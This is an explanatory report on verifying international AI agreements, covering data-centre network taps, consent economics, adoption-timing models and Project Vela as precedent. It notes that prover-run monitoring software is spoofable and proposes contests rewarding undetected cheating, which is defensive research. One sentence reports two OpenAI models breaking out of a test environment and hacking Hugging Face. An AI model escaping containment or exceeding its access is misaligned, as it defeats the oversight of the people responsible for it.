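# Developing Coordination Technology Before Its Mutual Adoption

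## Building a coordination tool and agreeing to rely on it

Coordination technology consists of tools that help parties reach or keep an agreement. Verification tools check whether the parties comply. For example, an instrument can confirm that a sealed crate holds a real nuclear warhead. Mediation tools help the parties find terms. A program could, for instance, read both sides' positions and draft a compromise. One capable group can invent either kind of tool by itself, but rivals can use it between them only if they all agree to.

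Amodo, a hardware engineering firm in Sheffield, is building a verification pilot, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The pilot uses network taps, which copy the traffic passing along a cable, on a rack of NVIDIA H200s, chips for training and running AI models. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, describe how such a system might work. It would log an AI model's inputs and outputs, and a separate cluster of chips would rerun the job to check whether the same output appears. They credit Amodo, and before it a group called Ulyssean, with prototypes that use physical taps.

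Amodo needs nobody's permission for this, since it controls the rack. But if the British government wanted to know what a data centre in Shenzhen had been running, it would need the Chinese authorities to let someone install a tap on the building's cables and let inspectors confirm that no other cable left the building. The hardware already in the data centre would not be a major obstacle, because taps can be added to existing sites, as Cankaya points out in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*. Until the Chinese authorities give permission, though, the British government can't learn what the Shenzhen data centre has run from a tap in Sheffield, however well that tap works.

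People who work on verification call the party whose conduct is being checked the prover and the party doing the checking the verifier. In an agreement between rivals, each side usually plays both roles.

### What compute verification has to establish

Compute verification means checking how AI chips in data centres are used, ideally without seeing anyone's models, data or code. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) limits the task to large-scale use, meaning thousands of AI chips running for several months. It divides the task in two, with the verifier confirming that a country has described its declared uses accurately and that the country has no undeclared large-scale uses.

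For example, a country might declare that it spent the spring using a cluster of 20,000 chips to answer customers' questions with a model that had passed an agreed safety test. To check the declared use, the verifier would want to know whether the recorded answers came from that model and whether the model passes the test. To check for undeclared uses, the verifier would want to know whether the country also used the cluster for something else that spring, and whether it has another cluster that it never mentioned.

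*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a gateway that would fingerprint all the traffic entering and leaving a data centre. The gateway is meant to expose undeclared work in a known cluster, and it would supply raw evidence for checking declared work. Other tools would be needed to check whether a model passes a safety test and to find hidden data centres. Even in a known cluster, a secret job could still run, though the gateway would make it hard to get the results out of the building.

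For this reason Baker and colleagues want several layers of evidence. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services. Baker and colleagues think each layer, fully developed, could verify compliance on its own, but they expect a determined cheater to get around the technical ones until much more research is done. Intelligence is the layer a state may be able to run without the other side's consent. Arms controllers use the term "national technical means" for the part of this work done with a state's own satellites and other sensors rather than with human agents.

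### How contributions combine

The difference between inventing a tool and adopting it has a close parallel in the economics of public goods. A public good is one that many people can enjoy at once and nobody can be excluded from. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of such a good was the sum of everyone's contributions. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, considered two alternatives: the best-shot rule, under which the amount equals the largest single contribution, and the weakest-link rule, under which it equals the smallest.

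In this example, three countries contribute 2, 5 and 9 units. The table shows how much of the good all three enjoy, and what happens when one of them contributes more.

| Rule | Contributions of 2, 5 and 9 | The largest rises from 9 to 12 | The smallest rises from 2 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | 16 | 19 | 18 |
| Best-shot | 9 | 12 | 9 |
| Weakest-link | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Under the weakest-link rule, the leading country's three extra units provide no benefit. Hirshleifer's example, which Brooks retells in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, is a low-lying island called Anarchia where each inhabitant builds a stretch of the sea wall. Everybody floods once the water rises above the lowest stretch. The standard example of a best-shot good is asteroid defence, because one successful interception protects the whole planet.

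Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* applied this way of thinking to goods that only states can supply to one another. AI Impacts (2016) reproduces his table, which lists knowledge alongside asteroid defence as a good that a single best effort can supply. Disease eradication is a weakest-link good. Resources' *why we need to focus on global public goods* recounts that the last case of endemic smallpox was found in Somalia in 1977, and that the disease might still be circulating if nobody had isolated that patient. Another column in Barrett's table covers mutual restraint, where the good consists in countries not doing something, such as testing nuclear weapons. A treaty limiting AI development would belong in that column, but the knowledge of how to verify it is a single-best-effort good.

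Even when one actor is enough, none may come forward. Hirshleifer found that voluntary supply falls short most under the best-shot rule, less under summation, and least under the weakest-link rule. Anyone who expects somebody else to make the best shot can save the money, whereas an islander who skimps on the wall floods along with the neighbours. According to the essay in Resources, some country would surely pay to deflect an asteroid because that country alone would gain so much. Verification research lacks that incentive because a country that pays for a tool benefits only if other governments later consent to its use.

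Spending so far fits this picture. The head of Amodo, who writes as tomsmilton, estimates in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that about 15 engineers worldwide work full-time on AI verification, and that all technical research on it for international agreements has cost less than £15 million to date. The article attributes this low investment to a first-mover problem and a bystander effect. The figures need some caution because Amodo would gain from more funding, but even several times £15 million would be little compared with the price of one large AI data centre.

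### Why one refusal gives zero

Consent is a harsher matter than a sea wall. A low wall gives some protection, but a government either lets the tap in or keeps it out. Write each required party's consent as *a*, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The value of a verification tool is then, roughly,

value = (quality of the best tool anyone has built) × *a*₁ × *a*₂ × … × *a*ₙ

The first factor follows the best-shot rule. If three laboratories build tools of quality 3, 6 and 9, the parties can take the one rated 9 and ignore the rest. The other factors are the consents, and one zero among them makes the whole product zero. Doubling the quality of the best tool to 18 leaves it at zero. (With only ones and zeros, the product of the consents equals the smallest of them, so unanimity is the weakest-link rule in its most extreme form.)

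Each extra party whose consent is needed makes agreement less likely. If every party had an 80 per cent chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance that all would agree would be 64 per cent with two parties and 33 per cent with five. Negotiators can reduce the number of parties whose consent they need. Barrett's table includes goods, such as technical standards, for which participation only has to pass a threshold, and two leading AI powers could likewise make a pact without waiting for everyone else. Leaving a country out removes a possible veto, but it also adds a place where a computing cluster could be hidden.

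Real consents are not independent, because a government is more likely to agree if it expects its rival to agree. A small game that Brooks takes from a textbook by Hirshleifer and a co-author captures this. Two players each decide whether to pay a cost of 1, and each receives a benefit of 2 only if both pay. Each gains 1 if both pay, a player who pays alone loses 1, and nobody gains or loses if neither pays. It is stable for both to pay or for neither to pay, because a player who switches alone ends up worse off. Hirshleifer and the co-author think it sensible to expect both to pay, since that is better for both. That expectation is much less obviously sensible between governments that distrust each other.

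Suppose one player puts the chance that the other will pay at *p*. Paying then brings 2*p* − 1 on average, which is positive only if *p* is above one half. For a general benefit *b* and cost *c*, the condition is *p* > *c*/*b*. For a government deciding on a data-centre tap, *c* covers installation, slower operations and above all the risk that the device leaks secrets. With *b* at 2, research that cuts *c* from 1 to 0.5 lowers the required trust from one half to one quarter. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) likewise expect research and policy work now to improve the prospects for later agreements by reducing costs and security concerns.

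The benefit *b* is harder for engineers to change. A tool that catches cheating more reliably raises it, since an agreement is worth more to a side whose rival cannot secretly break it. But a government that expects to win an AI race may see little benefit in any agreement. If *b* is smaller than *c*, the condition requires a probability above one, so the government will not agree, however confident it is in the other side.

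Brooks objects to the island story that an islander who distrusts the neighbours can also wall off the inland side of the property and stay dry whatever they do. In Brooks's two-person version, this means walling three sides instead of the two needed with cooperation, which costs half as much again. The objection also applies to arms control verification, where national technical means serve the same purpose as the inland wall. A state that cannot get its taps accepted can spend more on satellites and on intercepting communications. It will learn something, but it is doubtful how much it would learn about what happens inside a data centre, and Baker and colleagues list the effectiveness of intelligence work as unclear.

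### From research to reliance

A coordination tool goes through several stages between its first design and the point when governments depend on it, and a single actor can complete only the early ones.

| Stage | What has to happen | Can one actor complete it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Research and prototype | Somebody designs the tool and runs it on their own hardware | Yes |
| Readiness | The tool works well enough, against people trying to cheat it, to be offered for adoption | Largely, if the actor can find attackers as skilled as a state's |
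| Acceptance period | The parties inspect, test and install the tool | No |
| Reliance, or mutual adoption | Every required party has the tool in operation and has agreed to depend on it | No |

A prototype can be far from ready for use. Besides surveying taps, Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a simpler mechanism, a limit on the traffic between groups of chips. It works because training a large model across many machines needs far more communication than answering users' questions. On a test cluster with four chips, training sent about one gigabyte per second between machines, while answering questions sent about ten kilobytes per second, roughly 100,000 times less. The monitor even caught a training method designed to communicate rarely. Yet Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their version "trivially spoofable", because the monitoring software runs on the prover's machines and the prover could make it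 report anything.

The gateway of Cankaya and colleagues was at an earlier stage when they published, with a detailed design but no hardware demonstration. Their simulation, written in Python, handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,500 times as much. They cite existing network equipment that handles such speeds, so closing this gap is probably the easy part. They estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. Specialists in cybersecurity and physical security would then have to attack it.

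That last step determines who the "one actor" can be. Lucid Computing, a startup, is trying to organise attacks by outsiders. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* proposes that a host institute write the test plan for equipment on two eight-chip servers, without Lucid reviewing the plan beforehand, and that the results be published whether or not the equipment does well. The head of Amodo argues that serious attack testing needs the experience of a nation-state. If so, a private laboratory can build the prototype, but readiness requires a government, or at least a government's help, though still not two rival governments.

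Both sides have to accept the equipment, and each must do its own checking. The verifier has to satisfy itself that the equipment reports the truth, which specialists call authentication. The prover has to satisfy itself that the equipment is safe and reveals no more than was agreed, which they call certification. The protocol that Sarbakysh and Moskvin wrote for their traffic limit needs the prover's consent at several steps. The verifier proposes a limit, and the prover accepts it or bargains. The prover then installs the monitor on its own machines, sets up the reports and vouches that they are complete. The verifier has nothing to check until all of this is done.

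Harack and colleagues think that verifying AI work in data centres could be possible within a few years, given serious effort. One scheme they describe needs special-purpose hardware in the data centres, plus a separate data centre that both sides have verified and that can run checks on secret data. One country could manufacture the hardware alone, but installing it abroad and setting up the shared site would require both sides to cooperate from the start.

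Parties that already want to cooperate can go through the later stages quickly, at least on a small scale. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, reports that three organisations that were not rivals, the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic, jointly inspected code and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation, without any organisation revealing its data to the others. Harack also warns that the commercial technology behind such demonstrations was never designed to resist a great power.

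Rival governments have to want an agreement before they will rely on a coordination tool, and that willingness has its own causes. It may come years before or after the tool is ready. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that about 40 researchers and representatives of companies and nonprofits met at a workshop in Berkeley and reached no clear consensus on how much a fully tested system would change leaders' decisions. Cankaya's argument for starting early does not depend on the answer. If leaders one day conclude that AI poses extreme risks and that little time remains, they will be able to use only tools that already exist.

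## How earlier research changes the expected date of adoption

If leaders can only use tools that already exist, finishing the research sooner should bring an agreement sooner. How much sooner depends on what else is delaying it. If two governments are ready to sign and lack only the tool, each month cut from the research brings the agreement forward by a month. But a tool finished a year early will go unused for an extra year if neither government wants an agreement.

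A small model can roughly estimate how earlier research changes the expected date of adoption. It is an unpublished illustration made for this report, and it leaves out a great deal.

### The waiting time, step by step

Suppose research starts today and the tool is ready after *R* years. The parties all become willing to adopt it at a random time, with a yearly rate of *a* before the tool is ready and *b* afterwards. A rate of 0.2 means a bit less than one chance in five each year, and an average wait of 1/0.2, or five years. Assume for now that once the parties are all willing, they stay willing. When the tool is ready and they are all willing, the acceptance period begins and lasts *A* years.

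Nothing can happen before year *R*. The chance that the parties are still unwilling at that point is e^(−*aR*), the standard formula for a random event that arrives at a constant rate. If they are already willing, they start the acceptance period at once. If not, they take another 1/*b* years on average to become so. (With a constant rate, the years already spent waiting don't shorten the wait that remains.) The average delay after readiness is therefore e^(−*aR*) × 1/*b*, and the whole sum is

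expected years to adoption = *R* + e^(−*aR*)/*b* + *A*

If research takes three years, acceptance takes one year and both rates are 0.2, the expected time to adoption is 3 + 0.55 × 5 + 1, or about 6.7 years. If research takes only one year, the chance that the parties are still unwilling when the tool is ready rises from 55 to 82 per cent. The average wait for them then grows from 2.7 years to 4.1, and the expected total is about 6.1 years. Shortening research by two years therefore brings the expected date of adoption forward by only about eight months.

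| Yearly rate of willingness | Research takes 3 years | Research takes 1 year | Years saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 before and after readiness | 6.74 | 6.09 | 0.65 |
| 1 before and after readiness | 4.05 | 2.37 | 1.7 |
| 0.2 before readiness, 0.4 after | 5.37 | 4.05 | 1.3 |

With a rate of 1, the parties become willing within a year on average, so the research is the bottleneck, and finishing it two years earlier brings adoption forward by most of that time. With a rate of 0.2, willingness is the bottleneck, and most of the two years is lost. The bottom row also starts with a rate of 0.2, but a working tool doubles that rate, which doubles the time saved.

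A small cut in research time brings the expected date of adoption forward by 1 − (*a*/*b*)e^(−*aR*) years for each year cut. When the two rates are equal, this is the chance that the parties are already willing when the research ends, since finishing early then helps only if they are waiting. The saving is never more than one year per year cut, and it reaches that limit if *a* is zero, meaning that nobody will consider an agreement until they have seen a working tool. The saving therefore depends heavily on whether readiness raises willingness, and the Berkeley workshop reached no consensus on that.

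The averages don't show when faster research helps. With both rates at 0.2, the chance of adoption within five years is 55 per cent whether the research takes one year or three, because either way the parties have to become willing by the end of the fourth year. In this case, faster research helps only if they become willing early. Cutting the research from three years to one raises the chance of adoption within three years from zero to 33 per cent. If having the technology ready doubles the rate at which the parties become willing, the five-year chance also rises, from 63 to 75 per cent.

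Unlike shortening the research, shortening the acceptance period always brings adoption forward by the full amount cut, because acceptance comes last, when everybody is already waiting. For the most reluctant parties in the table, cutting acceptance from twelve months to four would bring adoption forward as much as taking two years off the research.

### When willingness does not last

Assuming that willingness lasts is optimistic, because elections bring in new leaders and frightening incidents fade from the news. Suppose instead that it lasts two and a half years. The research takes two years. The acceptance period also takes two years, one for inspection and testing and then one for installation.

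If the researchers start work when the opening comes, the parties need four years and miss it by eighteen months. If the research is already done, they need two years and have six months to spare. But if distrust stretches the inspection and testing to two years, they need three years and miss the opening, even though the tool was ready on the first day.

In this example, earlier research helps only if it started at least eighteen months before the opening. A project that is only one year along when the opening comes still needs three more years, so it finishes too late. If willingness lasted, finishing late would only delay the agreement, but here it prevents one at least until the next opening.

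Nobody knows in advance how long an opening will last. If openings close at random and last two and a half years on average, the chance that one stays open for the four years needed without earlier research is 20 per cent. With the research already done, only two years are needed, and the chance rises to 45 per cent. An extra year of distrustful inspection would lower it to 30 per cent, losing more than half of that gain.

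### Who pays for research that may never be used

So far the research simply happens. Somebody has to pay for it, and an actor who looks only to its own interest will do so if

own benefit from the agreement × chance of adoption > cost of the research

Suppose an agreement would be worth £1 billion to a country, and the research costs £50 million. The country should pay for the research if it raises the chance of adoption by more than 5 percentage points. If it raises the chance by only 4 points, the country's expected gain is £40 million, so it would be better off not paying for the research alone. But if a rival would also gain £1 billion, their combined expected gain is £80 million, and both would come out ahead by paying half each.

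*Getting to Zero*, Scott Barrett's 2022 slides on climate technology treaties, sets out the conditions under which no country gains enough to fund clean-technology research alone, although every country would gain if each paid its share. Barrett assumes that countries will certainly adopt the technology once research has made adoption worthwhile. Doubt about adoption makes the research harder to fund, because it lowers every country's expected benefit without lowering the cost.

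Spending on energy research may be an example of this. In *The Coming Global Climate–Technology Revolution*, Barrett (2009) reports that members of the International Energy Agency spent less on it after they negotiated the climate convention of 1992, and only slightly more after the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. The pattern was much the same in countries that joined Kyoto and countries that stayed out. Barrett attributes this partly to free riding, but he thinks the bigger problem is that climate research is useful only if governments then cooperate to raise the price of carbon, which they had mostly failed to do. Low oil prices in the 1990s probably contributed too. He points to one exception, the ITER fusion reactor in France, which governments funded jointly and which promises large benefits unrelated to the climate. By the same logic, verification research should be easier to fund where it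 has another use, such as protecting data centres from theft.

Greater confidence in adoption doesn't solve the problem either. If the chance of adoption rises to 10 per cent, each of the two countries expects a gain of £100 million and would be willing to spend the £50 million alone, but would still rather the other paid. A country that pays nets £50 million, one that lets the other pay nets £100 million, and if neither pays, both get nothing. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. If neither country has any reason to go first, the stable outcome is for each to pay with a probability of one half, which leaves the research unfunded a quarter of the time. With five such countries, it goes unfunded 42 per cent of the time. More potential funders make it less likely that anyone pays, which fits the bystander effect that the head of Amodo complains of.

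The funders could sign an agreement about the research itself. In the model of El-Sayed and Rubio (2014), in *Sharing R&D Investments in Cleaner Technologies to Mitigate Climate Change*, at most six countries join such an agreement, and the number drops to three as members share less information with each other. *Sharing R&D Investments in Breakthrough Technologies to Control Climate Change* (2017) finds that an agreement among all countries is stable if climate damage is severe enough and not too much of the knowledge leaks to others. Six countries would be plenty to fund AI verification research if its cost stays near the present level. The limit on leaks is a bigger problem, because a verification method is useless unless it reaches the rival.

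### Building an option early

A government can also treat early research as an option, something it may never use but couldn't obtain quickly if it suddenly needed it. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) apply this reasoning to AI regulation, arguing that governments should hold off on heavy rules for now but spend freely on the capacity to regulate later: expert staff, secure channels for information, protection for whistleblowers, and testing of the most advanced models.

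Winter and Bullock assume that AI might bring about a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years, that nobody knows what form it would take, that a technology with such military importance will need some government oversight, and that the capacity for that oversight takes years to build. They write that if governments start only when the risks are unmistakable, "the decisive window for proportionate action will likely have closed". The same reasoning applies to hiring and building institutions as to hardware in the two-and-a-half-year opening.

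They are willing to waste a lot of money, and consider a 5 per cent chance that a measure will achieve something ample justification for it. Under the investment condition, a 5 per cent chance is enough if the benefit is more than twenty times the cost. The roughly £15 million spent on AI verification research to date would then have been worthwhile if success were expected to bring more than £300 million, which is far less than the stakes they have in mind. The weakness of this reasoning is that almost any project can meet the condition. If the benefit is large enough, a few per cent chance of success will do, and the condition no longer helps anyone choose between projects.

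Winter and Bullock write about governments' power to regulate at home and don't themselves extend their argument to verification. They think an international treaty prohibiting frontier AI development is a bad idea and has no realistic chance in the near future. A government that has hired good inspectors can send them into its own country's laboratories whenever it likes, but a government that has developed a good network tap needs its rival's permission to use it, so the chance of ever using it is smaller. The tap may also become less useful if the networks it was designed for are replaced before the rival gives permission.

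Winter and Bullock answer four objections, most of which also apply to coordination technology. One is that regulators with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock admit that officials might misuse these powers, but they think the remedy is supervision by elected bodies, and that keeping regulators deliberately weak is short-sighted. Similarly, the existence of a finished verification tool could tempt leaders into a treaty they would have been right to refuse.

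Flexible agencies may also have less democratic legitimacy, since they can move fast partly by skipping public consultation. Winter and Bullock accept that speed has to be balanced against legitimacy, but they expect worse from a government that is caught unprepared and improvises, for instance by banning private companies from advanced AI and building it in its own crash programme.

They left wider emergency powers off their list of proposals because of the danger that governments would abuse them. They argue that many of their measures would help a government protect its citizens without giving it new ways to threaten them. Verification equipment would have to meet the same standard, because a device that lets inspectors see how a data centre is being used could let them see too much.

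They respond to people who think private governance is enough by arguing that the leading proposals still need a competent public office to license the private regulators, and that an industry consortium can't force a defecting member to comply. This argument is even stronger for verification between states, because no company can consent on its government's behalf. Bullock (2026), in a shorter version of the case, also addresses people who want strict rules immediately. Building capacity doesn't go far enough for them, but they should still prefer it to the status quo.

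### What models of climate treaties show

Economists have formally studied whether a new technology can rescue a treaty, mostly in work on climate treaties. The setting resembles AI verification in that a few countries can develop the technology, but its full value depends on many adopting it.

Barrett (2006), in *Climate Treaties and "Breakthrough" Technologies*, concluded that a treaty built around a breakthrough technology generally does no better than an ordinary one, unless the technology becomes cheaper or more useful as more countries adopt it. Narita and Wagner (2011), in *Expectation-Driven Climate Treaties with Breakthrough Technologies*, restate the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten countries can each keep their conventional methods, for a net gain of 1, or switch to a technology that brings the adopter 5. Switching costs 10 for a country that does it alone and 1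 less for every other country that has switched. A lone adopter therefore loses 5. If six others have switched, the cost is 4 and the country nets 1, the same as with conventional methods. If all nine others have switched, the cost is 1 and the country nets 4. The tipping point is therefore six others, and a country prefers to switch only when more than six others have switched.

Research can lower the tipping point. If it cuts the cost for a lone adopter from 10 to 8, and other costs in proportion, five other adopters are enough to make switching worthwhile. Barrett's 2022 slides describe three kinds of research. Some lowers costs without changing anyone's decision, and some lowers the tipping point. A third kind turns a prisoners' dilemma, in which each country does best by not switching whatever the others do, into a game where all are content to switch if the rest do. In the waiting-time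 model, this third kind would make *b* larger than *a*. For a verification agreement, though, the tipping point can't fall below the number of parties whose consent is required, so research can only lower what each of them risks by consenting.

Passing the tipping point depends partly on countries' confidence that others will follow. Narita and Wagner add a delay, with some countries able to adopt immediately and others only later. The early countries gain only if the later ones follow, and the later ones have no reason to adopt unless the early ones already have. Both success and failure are then stable, and which one happens can depend entirely on what the early countries expect. Narita and Wagner suggest that visible commitments by the later countries could tip the balance. Having the tool ready would not by itself make the early countries confident that the others will follow.

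Hoel and de Zeeuw (2009), in *Can a focus on breakthrough technologies improve the performance of international environmental agreements?*, are more optimistic than Barrett was in 2006. In their model, the cost of adoption falls as countries' total research spending rises. In their example with 20 countries, each adoption brings every country a benefit of 1 and costs the adopter 225 divided by total research spending. If the countries spend 225 between them, the cost falls to 1 and each country adopts for its own sake, without a treaty.

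| Outcome | Total research | Net benefit per participant | Net benefit per outsider | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody funds research | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| All fund research until adoption pays for each alone | 225 | 7.75 | – | 7.75 |
| Stable coalition of 16 | 60 | 8.5 | 16 | 10 |
| Full cooperation | 67 | 13.29 | – | 13.29 |

The coalition of 16 is stable because, if one member left, the remaining 15 would dissolve it. They would get about 7.25 each by continuing, but 7.75 by returning to the outcome where all 20 pay. Each member therefore expects 7.75 from leaving and 8.5 from staying, so it stays. The four outsiders still get the most.

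This example is limited as evidence about verification in two ways. First, the coalition forms before the research begins, so the model supports including research in an agreement more than it supports doing research to obtain one. Second, research can make an agreement unnecessary in the climate case, because a clean technology that is cheap enough is worth having whatever other countries do. But even a very cheap tap that reassures a foreign government has little value to a country that has no agreement with that government.

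Cheaper technology can still determine whether a treaty holds. *Climate Treaties and Backstop Technologies* (Barrett, 2010) simulated 100 countries negotiating over both ordinary emission cuts and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. When removal cost 79.5 per unit, the combined treaty collapsed. At 19.5, it held with 20 members, and the total benefit was about six times that of a treaty on emission cuts alone, but only a ninth of the benefit of full cooperation.

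Other models give reasons for caution about research before a treaty. *Climate cooperation with technology investments and border carbon adjustment* (Helm and Schmidt, 2015) finds that early investment makes free riding more attractive, although it also notes that cheaper abatement increases what countries could gain by cooperating. Free riding seems less of a concern for verification research, because a country can stay out of a climate treaty and still enjoy the cleaner air, but a leading AI power can't refuse inspection and still have an agreement that requires its consent.

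Bargaining is a more serious problem. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024), a survey of the field, explains that a country which has already invested in renewable energy can cut emissions cheaply, so countries that have invested less can insist that it cut more. Countries foresee this and invest less before the talks, and in some cases all of them end up worse off than if no talks had been expected. Something similar could happen to a government that fitted monitoring equipment in its own data centres before a treaty, since its rival could accept the concession and ask for another. A published design is probably safer in this respect because it lowers the cost for both sides.

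Harstad's survey also covers monitoring. With no world government to enforce a treaty, a country keeps its promises only if it would gain less from cheating than it would lose when the others found out and stopped cooperating. A treaty can therefore require less when cheating is less likely to be detected. Suppose that countries value next year's benefits at 90 per cent of this year's, and that a detected violation ends cooperation for good. Harstad's condition then implies that raising the yearly chance of detection from 10 to 50 per cent would let each country credibly promise cuts about 70 per cent deeper.

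## What one country or funder can build alone

A country can start improving its ability to detect treaty violations before the treaty exists. The United States did this with Project Vela, its programme for detecting nuclear tests. The Defense Department started Vela on 2 September 1959, almost four years before the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in August 1963. Test ban talks were already under way when Vela began, and according to Sandia Lab News (2023), negotiators in Geneva had recognised by 1958 that all sides would need a way to verify a ban.

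### Project Vela

*Vela Uniform* (Bates, 1961) reports that spending on the part of the programme that dealt with underground explosions rose from $10 million in one fiscal year to a rate of about $66 million the next, which made that part the largest earth-science project in the country. The later rate is roughly $700 million a year in today's money, more than thirty times what the head of Amodo thinks everyone together has ever spent on verification research for AI agreements. The money paid for basic seismology, better instruments, prototype detection stations and experimental explosions. *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (National Research Council, 1997) puts total spending on seismology before 1970 at $202 million, unadjusted for inflation, with large sums going to seismometer arrays and a worldwide network of standard seismographs.

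Underground tests were the hardest to verify because seismologists could not always tell an explosion from an earthquake. On-site inspectors could settle doubtful cases, but they could also spy. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recounts that in early 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Daley regards both numbers as political judgements about how much doubt each government would tolerate. The two sides never agreed on a number, and they left underground tests out of the treaty.

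The treaty they signed banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and provided for no inspections. Each side watched the other with its own equipment. The first pair of Vela satellites, which tested whether explosions in space were detectable from orbit, went up on 16 October 1963, ten weeks after the signing. The seismologists waited much longer for a treaty that covered everything they were working on. A seismic research centre funded by Vela's parent agency grew into the prototype data centre for the comprehensive test ban of the 1990s, more than thirty years after the Vela programme began.

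Vela is good evidence that one government can build monitoring tools on a large scale without its rival's help, but weaker evidence that such research leads to an earlier agreement. The 1963 treaty covered the tests that each side could monitor from outside. It left out underground tests, and four years of well-funded seismology had not settled the argument over inspections for them. Most AI verification resembles the problem of verifying underground tests. A satellite can find a large data centre, but finding out what the chips are doing takes equipment or people inside the building.

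### Calls for a similar effort on AI

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and more than 1,300 a week later, according to *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), from Josh Gottheimer's office. According to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped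 with the wording.

The signatories want the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems design and train their successors. They don't ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to do not want a pause, though they worry about where the technology is heading. In this report's terms, they are asking for readiness and leaving adoption for later. The statement came soon after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

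The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, then worked out what the government might do about it. Its report describes verification as a very young field, with barely 50 people working on it worldwide even on an optimistic count. (The figure of 15 given by the head of Amodo covers only full-time engineers.) The report's central proposal is an AI Verification Consortium, led jointly by industry and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests AI models. The consortium would decide what needs verifying and by when, award grants, and arrange access to hardware.

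Philanthropists could set up such a consortium by themselves, but the Institute for Progress thinks government involvement would probably be crucial, because competing AI companies may not work closely together without it and officials know which claims an international agreement would need to check. So even research that needs no foreign consent may need several parties at home to cooperate.

Hardware is a large part of the cost. According to the Institute for Progress, one up-to-date AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack over $3 million, and an ideal cluster for building prototypes tens of millions. One such cluster could cost more than all the research so far. The consortium would ask AI and cloud companies to donate equipment for shared testbeds, where engineers could also try to break each other's devices.

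The institute also wants two kinds of prize. Small ones would go to whoever solves a well-defined problem, such as working out from power readings what kind of job a cluster is running. The other kind would be a larger competition that gives each team a cluster of under one megawatt and has the teams make mock agreements about how to use their clusters. Teams would win money for cheating without being caught, or for proving that another team had cheated. This would provide some of the hostile testing that a tool needs before it is ready, though a real government trying to cheat would have a far larger budget than the teams.

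Working components still have to fit together at a reasonable cost, so the institute proposes a pilot data centre built for verification from the start, with the intelligence agencies looking for ways around its safeguards. It also recommends that the National Science Foundation pay for the underlying science and that DARPA, the military research agency, pay for complete prototypes. Its precedent for the DARPA programme is Vela, which the agency ran under an earlier name.

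It is unclear how much governments have committed to this work since the summer of 2026. A draft bill in Congress by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would give CAISI $100 million a year, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. That is more than the $84 million minimum the Institute for Progress recommends, but either sum would have to cover everything the agency does. The bill's "independent verification organizations" are outside auditors for American AI companies, and their work would overlap only partly with checking a foreign government's data centres.

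### What each method still lacks

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware-related mechanisms by how close they are to use. Most of those that already work depend on a cooperative cloud company or on ordinary administration, such as billing records and export licences. The mechanisms that a treaty would need most are the least mature.

Verification methods that rely on people are the closest to being usable. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check a ban on certain kinds of AI research, many of which have long precedents. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Members of the Chemical Weapons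 Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, although none has ever done so.

Nobody knows how often such methods would catch a determined government. Baker and colleagues note that whistleblowing depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are, and that interviews depend on how well those people can lie. Better lie detection would help, but scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable. Scher also expects AI systems to be doing a large share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. That would leave fewer people who know enough to report a violation.

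Data centres already meter their electricity, and a long training run shows up as a high, steady load, but a climate simulation can look much the same. Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would raise a false alarm. Software that also uses network traffic and chip activity has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but on clusters where nobody was trying to disguise it.

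Sensors could be more useful for accounting. Suppose a cluster can do 100 units of work a day and its owner declares a job that needs 60. The owner could explain the other 40 by saying that the job ran inefficiently and took up the whole cluster, so the verifier has to estimate how efficiently it should have run. Baker and colleagues list this estimate as an open research problem, along with tamper-proof enclosures for the servers.

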